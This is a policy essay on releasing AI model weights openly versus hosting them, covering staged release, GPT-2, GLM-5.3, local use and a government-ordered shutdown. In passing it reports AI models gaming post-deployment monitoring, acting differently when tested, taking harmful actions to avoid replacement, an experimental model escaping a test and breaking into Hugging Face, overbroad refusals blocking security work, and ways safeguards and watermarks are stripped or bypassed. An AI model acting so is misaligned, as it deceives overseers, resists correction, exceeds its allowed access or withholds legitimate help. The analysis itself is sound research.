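The asymmetry is a good reason to wait when a developer expects to learn something important soon. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because it applies equally every year, and a developer could use it to avoid ever publishing anything. Waiting also denies the weights to everyone who would have used them in the meantime. A developer that takes the argument seriously therefore needs to decide in advance what it is waiting to find out and what result would lead it to publish.

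### A toy calculation

The risk of publishing a model early depends on what the developer may have missed and on what people can already do with other models. A simple formula shows how the two interact. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

extra expected harm = p × H × s × (1 − c)

- **p** is the chance that the model has a serious danger that nobody has noticed.
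- **H** is the harm this danger would cause without any controls.
- **s** is the share of that harm that controls on a hosted service would stop.
- **c** is the share that would be possible anyway with models already public.

The result is a form of marginal risk.

Suppose that p is 0.02, H is 1,000 and s is 0.5. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and hosting would stop half of it, or 10. Publishing the weights adds 1 if public models already make 90% of that preventable harm possible, and 8 if they make 20% of it possible.

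| Toy case | p | H | s | c | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models are already public | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Few similar models are public | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Few are public, but the host's controls are weak | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| A year later: more testing, and rivals have caught up | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If publishing now rather than in a year brought benefits worth 3 units, the developer should publish in the first case and wait in the second. It should also publish in the third, because the hosted service wouldn't prevent enough harm to justify waiting. The fourth row shows the second case after the wait. The extra harm has fallen from 8 to 0.5, partly because the developer has learned more about its model and partly because other companies have released theirs. The part of the fall caused by those other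 releases doesn't benefit society, which now faces the harm from those models.

The type of early version also matters because it changes the values in the formula. A preview tends to have a high p. A superseded model usually has a lower p, and its c may be high if rivals have published something as good. A smaller model released before the full one may have a lower H, but its c depends on which models already run on the same hardware.

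None of these quantities is easy to measure, and p is the hardest because it concerns something nobody has found. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that later improvements can make an open model much more capable than the original tests showed, so p should also include dangers that don't exist on the day of release. The formula also assumes that s and c are independent. If a host mostly stops crude misuse that people could easily carry out with another model, multiplying s by c overstates what hosting achieves.

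### Alignment faults found after release

A fault in a model's behavior can also harm people who have no bad intentions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI could not have recalled once people had downloaded it. People were downloading it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

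Even if OpenAI published a corrected version, many users would probably keep the old one. Seger and colleagues note that developers who build on ordinary open-source software fail to install updates more often than not, even though the updates make their products work better. A safety update to an AI model often removes a capability, which gives some users a reason to refuse it. That reason is weaker when the fault harms the user, as it did with GPT-4o, but a company that has fine-tuned the faulty model for its own product would have to repeat that work on the new one.

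Hosting also carries a risk. OpenAI introduced the fault in GPT-4o through an update to its hosted service. Someone who runs a downloaded model can test a version and keep using it, and a later mistake by the developer won't change it.

The most serious possibility is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open weights because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does, although one might expect a model that nobody can recall to make it more likely. They promise to add it if the evidence changes.

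Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, has a commercial interest in that judgement, but the judgement fairly describes the existing evidence. It doesn't show that open and closed models carry equal risk. Developers can't observe how people use downloaded models, as is acknowledged in the framework, so evidence of a difference would be hard to collect even if there were one.

According to Tse and colleagues, a popular open model can pass flaws on to other applications, including an ability to game post-deployment monitoring. They also report that more frontier models now recognise when they are being tested, as Muse Spark did, so a fault is more likely to appear only after release. However, open weights let many more researchers look for the fault.

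Amodei lists alignment problems among the risks that open weights may make worse, but he doesn't cite a case where this has happened. The known examples, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Gemma's false accusations, are more ordinary failures. They are a good reason to want the ability to correct a model, but weak evidence for or against loss of control.

### The objection that revocation only reaches customers

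Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter, thinks supporters of hosting greatly overrate the ability to revoke access. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that this ability comes from a company's contract with its API users, so it works only on the company's own customers. The people Amodei fears "were never customers", he writes. They can choose from two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, and most of the companies that publish the strongest ones are beyond the US government's reach.

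Some dangerous users sign up for hosted services. In its NTIA comment, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft found and disrupted hackers working for several governments, who had used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. This case does not show how often hosts catch such users.

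They do so because hosted models are often the best available. If a developer keeps a model on its servers, anyone who wants to use it has to go through the developer, unless someone steals the weights. Krikorian's objection is therefore strongest when attackers have a good substitute, meaning c is close to 1 in the toy calculation. OpenAI didn't report whether the hackers moved to another model. If they had to switch today, they would probably lose less than they would have then, because by Krikorian's account the gap between open and closed models narrowed sharply over the past year.

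Amodei accepts part of the objection, since he rejected a ban partly because it would miss the attackers. He and Krikorian differ over a new model that nobody can yet match. Cutting someone off from a preview of such a model may set them back by months, whereas someone who loses access to a small hosted model can usually download another that is about as good.

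## The case for releasing in stages

A developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its model is can put off part of the decision about releasing it. It can publish a small version first, or let a few outsiders use the full one, and hold back the next step if something goes wrong. Supporters hope this brings most of the benefits of open weights while leaving time to find problems. It works only if the developer learns something from each step that helps it decide on the next.

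### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. On familiar topics it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it expected few to do so at first and wanted the field to use that time to discuss what developers should publish.

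Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. The digital rights group EFF took no side on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

In May 2019 OpenAI decided to publish larger and larger versions of its language model, leaving time to study each one. Meanwhile, it would share the unpublished sizes privately with partners in AI and security. It released the last version on 5 November, the day ADTmag published *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

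| Weights published | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from surveys by Cornell University, one of four research partners, which asked people how credible they found the model's text. The largest version scored only 0.19 higher than the next largest, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish it. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Cornell recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and ran the survey for each model size on a different date. In the first round, 125 people read a real *New York Times* story about North Korea, and further groups of 125 read text by GPT-2. With groups of about that size, a difference of 0.19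 could easily come from who happened to take part.

In an earlier Cornell study, however, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

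OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the largest model. The company thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, because most text comes from people. On a website where a machine wrote one post in a hundred, a detector that is right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about five genuine posts for every machine-written one it caught.

OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. In August it had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans. It didn't say how bad either would have to be, so it is hard to tell whether the propaganda result came close to stopping the release.

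### How outsiders overtook the plan

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some had followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face held back its large model, as did a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built a similar system called Grover.

Then two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language modelling, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing at about $50,000. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tested. They argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if it was hard to copy.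 They also thought that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them.

OpenAI took nine months, but the delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for only about six. It lasted that long because several capable groups cooperated, and it ended when one group disagreed. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release, so the last step had become more a demonstration than a judgement about risk.

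OpenAI concluded that staged release combined with sharing among partners would probably be a key foundation of responsible publication. It did not follow this approach with its next model, GPT-3, which it hosted instead.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai staged its release differently, moving the same full model from hosted access to open weights. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments, and customers could use it through Z.ai's subscriptions and API.

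On 26 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that people had already been using Flash on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, though Z.ai had not confirmed that it was the developer. The full model, with 753 billion parameters, appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Of the two, only Flash came under the permissive MIT licence.

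A researcher at Concordia AI said in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote its framework for open models jointly with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. The delay was no longer than RedMonk found to be usual for Chinese developers, but the stated reason and the testing with partners were new.

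It is hard to tell what the two weeks changed. By 17 August Z.ai was already describing the protections it had added: a system that screened risky requests, another that monitored the model's work, and further training that taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training carries over to downloaded weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on 16 tests of ability but no results from safety tests, and no account of what the partners found or whether Z.ai altered the weights in response. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't report the results either.

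Outside assessments came too late to affect the decision to release the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published one on 17 September. At the end of that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged the released model's safeguards to be weak. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat such tests. If Z.ai had given independent testers the model in August and waited for their results, it could have acted on them before release.

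### Opening a model once a newer one has replaced it

A developer can also release a model in stages by selling access to it first and publishing its weights when a better one arrives. Meta did this with Muse Spark 1.2. Elon Musk's company xAI did much the same when it published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after launching Grok 4.

Releasing in stages appeals commercially because the developer charges for its best model and gives away one that fewer customers would pay for. The safety argument is that months of hosted use may reveal faults that tests missed, and that defenders have time to learn what such a model can do before it is released openly.

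However, a model is superseded when its developer finishes the next one, which may happen quickly. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 about six weeks after releasing version 1.3. A company that develops models quickly and follows this rule strictly would publish them sooner than a slower company, even if they were more dangerous. The completion of a newer model is therefore a convenient time to reconsider whether to publish the older model's weights, but it doesn't show that publishing them is safe.

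In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to publish them. Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving them. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears, researchers still have much to learn from old models, and in tests some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about their retirement.

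Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It is considering whether to keep a few available after retirement. Publishing the weights would shift the running costs to whoever wanted to use the model, and this argument for open release applies even to old or weak models. But Anthropic would permanently give up control of the model. Preserving the weights privately lets it decide later, and in the meantime outsiders can study a retired Claude model only with Anthropic's permission.

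### Proposals to match access to risk

Several proposals would tie the amount of access to evidence about a model's danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, starts from the problem that, without a common standard, one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. In its example, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly helping people create weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks aren't equivalent to Anthropic's undisclosed tests for dangerous abilities, so the example is better evidence of inconsistent practice than of equal danger.

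Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank release sensitive data to approved users. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox" without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

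Some proponents of staged release leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, for later. Limiting downloads to verified users carries a further risk, because a single leak makes the model openly available, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids leaks by keeping the model on the developer's systems, but researchers then depend on the developer for access.

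Tse and colleagues give more detail on how to set a threshold. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, under what rules, and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards, especially at the steps that would otherwise stop an attacker.
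- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The environment, the threats and the capability determine how much risk a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society is resilient enough to absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, if defences improve faster than attackers learn to use it.

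Tse and colleagues want this threshold to be lower for open models than for hosted ones. A host's filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk, so a hosted model would need more dangerous abilities than an open one to cause the same amount of harm. Publishing the weights also gives the model to everyone at once. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with ordinary users who might not know how to remove them. Developers should therefore judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could do with it after fine-tuning. The argument is sound, although it assumes that the host's controls work. Tse and colleagues note that some companies sell fine-tuning on hosted models, which can override the safeguards there too.

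The result places a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, with ordinary safety practices, but should suspend the release of a red one. It should restrict or stage access to a yellow model, for example by hosting it while the assessment continues or sharing it with vetted researchers. The usual safeguards that make a yellow model acceptable, such as identity checks and filters, are lost when the developer publishes the weights. So a staged release of a yellow model should end in open weights only if tests lower the estimate of its risk or society's defences improve enough to make it green.

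The framework gives no numbers for any of this and relies on an overall judgement of the four dimensions, so two developers could follow it honestly and put the same model in different zones. Its example of staged release in practice is GLM-5.3, but outsiders can't check which zone the model belonged in on 28 August without the results of Z.ai's evaluations.

### Deciding who the attacker is

A test of whether a model is too dangerous depends on who is assumed to be misusing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* examines the safety policies of 12 frontier developers and finds that most are vague on this point. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining either term. The startup Magic is the most specific, describing a talented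 computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Open developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of the kind, although they lose the most control after release.

The taxonomy would have developers describe an attacker by six attributes before they run a test:

1. technical sophistication;
2. prior knowledge of the field, such as biology;
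3. organisational capacity;
4. equipment and other infrastructure;
5. money;
6. time.

The number of attempts allowed in a test can change the result dramatically. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵), while one who makes a hundred has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A developer that tests with five attempts is in effect assuming that attackers have little time or money.

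A user's prior knowledge also matters. In a trial that the taxonomy describes, novices who could use several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. The trial provides good evidence about amateurs but almost none about trained teams, which might gain less from the same models or use the help to do much more harm.

Attacker profiles are particularly useful for staged release because each stage of hosted access admits different people. If the main worry is an amateur with a laptop, testing by expert security firms may miss the problem. A developer that releases open weights can't choose who uses the model, so it must consider all plausible attackers before publishing. The taxonomy helps describe these attackers, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable or when a developer should move to the next stage.

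### What each kind of stage can reveal

The most informative results OpenAI had in 2019 came from people with access to the unpublished model. Cornell researchers measured how credible its text was, and OpenAI trained its detector directly on that text. Public use of the smaller versions mainly showed that no misuse had been reported, which is weak evidence because nobody can watch what people do with downloaded copies. Letting partners study a large model is usually a better way to learn about it than publishing a small one.

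While a model is hosted, the developer can record real requests and see how people try to get round its safeguards, but not what they would do without those safeguards. If months of hosting pass without trouble, the model may be harmless, or the filters may just be working. To find out which, the developer has to attack the model by modifying its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such attacks necessary before open release, because tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs can underestimate the worst it could do.

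Having more users also makes rare faults easier to find. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations and a few partners hold 1,000 between them, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them sees it. After 50,000 conversations, that chance is below 1%, provided that people recognise the fault. A small group of experts is therefore well suited to investigating a danger the developer already suspects, such as skill at hacking, while a large hosted trial is more likely to reveal problems nobody thought of.

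### When a smaller model is a poor guide

Releasing smaller models first assumes that they give some warning about larger ones. GPT-2's credibility scores show that this warning can be unreliable even on a simple measure. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points. Someone who expected the next doubling to add about as much would have predicted roughly 7.4 for the largest version. It actually scored 6.91, so the prediction would have erred harmlessly by overstating the danger.

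The opposite mistake is easy to make with tasks that have many steps. Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 successful steps. A small model that completes each step 80% of the time would complete the attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). A larger model from the same family that completes each step 95% of the time would complete it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In testing, the small model would look nearly harmless, even though the larger one is only moderately better at each step. Real steps aren't independent, and attackers can retry them, but a moderate improvement at each step can still make an attack that usually fails succeed often.

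A model can gain abilities between versions without getting larger. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card every improvement came from post-training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Although Z.ai had a predecessor of the same size to go by, it wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected. Tse and colleagues offer a better rule than relying on the number of parameters. They recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer materially changes the data, the post-training, the architecture, the tools available to the model or the way it releases the model.

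If a small model already gives dangerous help, a larger model trained in the same way very probably will too, so the developer has good reason to stop. Finding no dangerous help in the small model is less useful, because the larger model still needs its own tests.

### When a delay is too short to matter

Waiting is useful if the developer or someone else uses the time. Z.ai released Flash openly two days before the full GLM-5.3, which left almost no time to study Flash and report a problem. Z.ai may have learned more from the model's earlier appearance as Ox Alpha, but people could only try that anonymous model through a hosted service, so they couldn't examine or fine-tune its weights.

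The two weeks before the full release gave Z.ai's partners time to try the model, but probably not enough to investigate it thoroughly, agree on changes with Z.ai and test the changed version. Defenders often need longer still. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders to give them a head start, and about five months later Anthropic described an open model as having similarly strong abilities.

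A long delay can also achieve little if another group publishes an equivalent model. After the Brown students released theirs, OpenAI could no longer prevent much by withholding its own. Replicating a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, but rival developers spend the money and many publish the weights. The right length for a delay therefore depends on what others are about to release, which the developer can only guess.

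Announcing a release date in advance helps partners and customers plan, but it also puts pressure on the developer to publish on time even if the tests are unfinished or the results are unclear. OpenAI avoided this pressure when it postponed gpt-oss in 2025 without setting a new date.

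## What changes when a model runs locally or offline

A developer can halt a staged release until it publishes the weights. After that, the controls on each copy depend mostly on where the copy runs. The table shows who holds six of these controls. The first row covers any model on its developer's servers, and the other four cover a model with published weights.

| Where the model runs | Filter requests | Keep logs | Close accounts | Install fixes | Stop a run | Mark output as AI-made |
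|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Another company's service | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Rented cloud machines | User | User (cloud company has billing records) | Cloud company | User | User, or cloud company by shutting off the machine | User |
| Own connected machine | User | User | Nobody | User | User | User |
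| Own machine, offline | User | User | Nobody | User, by carrying files to it | User | User |

A user who moves from a hosted service to a rented machine takes control of the filters and logs. If the user then moves to private hardware, no company can close their account or shut off the machine. Disconnecting that hardware changes almost nothing in the table, but it affects safety by limiting what the model can reach and what outsiders can notice.

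Developers can publish a filter along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. A company that hosts an open model decides what data to keep, whereas the developer of a closed model can set terms even when another company serves it. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for organisations that used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, even if they had previously arranged for nobody to keep their data.

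Whether a model's output carries a watermark also depends on who runs the model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that Claude's text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to seed a random number generator, which makes some plausible next words slightly more likely to be chosen. A long text then contains a statistical pattern that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This happens as the model chooses each word, so someone who runs downloaded weights can use software that skips the step. A developer could try to build a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the weights. A platform that finds no watermark in a text therefore learns little about whether a person wrote it.

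### The argument that local use raises the danger

Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that AI rules assume a visible company runs the model and can answer for it. Sokhansanj, an engineering researcher at Drexel University who also practises law, examines each point where a government might intervene and finds that local use makes intervention less effective at nearly all of them.

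The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Someone outside the EU could derive a small model from one of these models, and people in the EU could run it without regulators knowing. China's internet filters can block a foreign chatbot, but a single copy of a model on a portable drive gets past them. The EU and China both require labels on AI-made content, but a local user can remove them. The authorities would have to monitor personal computers to find out whether someone was using a local model to analyse private data or make deepfakes. Sokhansanj considers such monitoring both impractical and a violation of people's rights.

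The argument is strongest against rules that a company has to carry out, such as labelling or screening requests. It is weaker against laws that punish the harmful act itself. Fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster used, and it leaves other evidence, such as a bank transfer or files on a seized computer. Sokhansanj goes too far in describing local users as effectively invisible to prosecutors, who can often see what users do with the answers even though they can't see the prompts.

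In a small experiment in the same work, Sokhansanj gave 12 models two requests in May 2025, one for a post falsely announcing a new date for the US election and one for a post urging violent revolution in China. The hosted models mostly refused both. The five models running on a MacBook generally wrote the election post, sometimes with a warning, and four of them refused to write the China post. The fifth, a version of Alibaba's Qwen altered to remove its refusals, gave explicit instructions for attacks.

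The preprint concludes that local deployment "fundamentally alters model behavior". The experiment can't show this, because no model ran in both places. The hosted open models were all Meta's, while the local ones came from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, so the difference may reflect how each company trained its models. The same weights have the same tendency to refuse on a laptop as on a server, but running them locally removes the host's filters and lets the user swap in an altered version. The peer-reviewed version, *Local AI Governance* (2025), is more careful. It describes the test as "not intended as a rigorous analysis" and says that evidence on local AI "remains limited".

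In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the risk of exposure through providers' logs helped keep cyberattackers from making full use of AI agents after agents improved sharply in late 2025. Attackers who used a leading hosted model could open fake accounts and word their requests cleverly, but the provider still logged everything. If anyone later discovered the attack, the log would reveal their methods, goals and targets. Saxe believes GLM-5.2, the open predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, removed this risk. It was the first open model that many people considered able to carry out long tasks by itself, and an attacker could run it on eight Nvidia H200 processors "in a warehouse somewhere".

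Logs can strongly deter attackers because they accumulate. Suppose each attack independently has a 5% chance, a made-up figure, of leading investigators to the attacker's account. After 20 attacks, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one has done so, and the provider's log then exposes all 20. An attacker with a private model runs the same 5% risk each time, but being traced once exposes only that attack unless investigators also seize the machine.

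Saxe infers the deterrent effect of logging from how little attackers seemed to use agents. They may also have lacked the skill or been content with older methods. Some weren't deterred, and two of the examples he cites are Anthropic's reports of attackers who used Claude. But Anthropic could write those reports because it had records of what the attackers did. It is much clearer that logging helps expose some attackers than how many it deters. A model on private hardware gives investigators no such record unless they get hold of the machine.

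### The argument for keeping the model on one's own machine

The logs that help investigators are also the reason many honest users want a local model. Lawyers who type a client's secrets into a hosted service risk a security breach, and perhaps the loss of legal privilege, because the provider may record the conversation. Hospitals have similar worries. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to remove identifying details about patients from radiology reports, and others who built a chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure and can work offline.

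Providers have begun to respond to concerns about data retention. Anthropic said its 30-day retention rule had harmed its relations with customers. It dropped the requirement for business customers in September 2026 after they objected, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic's equivalent lets customers store the monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypt them with their own keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

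These systems weaken the case for local use among large companies, which can negotiate terms and check that the provider keeps to them. They help other users less. Anthropic retains what people type into its consumer apps, for example, and the new arrangements don't change that. Even companies must send their text to a machine that someone else runs, so a hospital that may not let records leave the building needs to run the model on site.

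Political activists have a stronger reason to avoid hosted models. A provider can track every prompt, and a government may be able to demand the records or tell the provider what its model must not discuss. Sokhansanj argues that people can use a local model to plan a campaign or write about a forbidden subject without either risk. Fraudsters get the same protection, and nobody has a technical way to protect activists without also protecting fraudsters.

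Local users can also avoid refusals that they consider too broad. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5, the strongest model it offered the public in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Such caution can hinder security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code when Hugging Face investigated, so the company used a Chinese open model. A local model may also have refusals trained into it, but the user can fine-tune it or look for another.

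Working without a connection is a more modest benefit, useful in remote clinics, on ships and in buildings that ban outside connections. In the preprint, Sokhansanj concedes that it matters less as internet access spreads. For most people, the bigger worry is that the service will stop working while they're still online.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Access to a hosted model can end suddenly, as a US government order showed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that shared the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive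 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Just over five hours after the order arrived, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) said the end of the standoff left the company and the administration in a "fragile truce".

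The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

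Supporters of hosting can point out that the controls worked. A government with a security concern got a model taken out of service the same evening, and Anthropic then fixed the weakness for every user at once. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June.

If Anthropic's account is right, the withdrawal also cut off hundreds of millions of people from a model over a technique that gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in defending its product, but it listed the models it had tested, so others could check that part of its account. The power to withdraw a dangerous model can also be used on a harmless one by mistake, and a complete case for hosting has to include that risk.

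Many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for the technology they depended on, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council warned that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but wouldn't prevent a shutdown.

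A downloaded model would have prevented a loss of access, but only to the model the user already had. Nobody outside Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running, because the weights weren't public. The order wouldn't have affected a European company running an older open model on its own servers, but it also wouldn't have affected a company using Anthropic's other models. Owning a copy matters most to someone who may lose every hosted service at once, as Guillou did. It doesn't protect against a legal ban, because a government can still forbid companies to use a model on their own machines, and most would obey.

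### Is a model safer when it can't reach anything?

Some of the risk from AI comes from what a model can access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that can turn a chatbot into an agent. An agent that can open files and run code can do far more than answer questions. If its owner disconnects the machine, the agent can act only on that machine. By this reasoning, offline use should be the safest kind.

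Disconnecting the machine prevents harm that the model would have to carry out over a network. But if a person can read the model's answer and act on it, disconnecting only keeps the conversation secret. The owner's motives also matter, since an owner who wants to cause harm can reconnect the machine at any time.

Dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, falls almost entirely into the second group. The user needs only text, which the model produces from its weights. Going offline removes web search, which OpenAI considered useful enough to give gpt-oss in its worst-case biology tests, but a user can download the relevant papers first. Specialised models also work offline. According to Sokhansanj, a high-end desktop computer can run Evo, a seven-billion-parameter model of genomes, to generate new DNA sequences. The remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials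 and equipment and doing the laboratory work, are physical and are the same online or offline. The main difference is that no provider sees a worrying series of questions.

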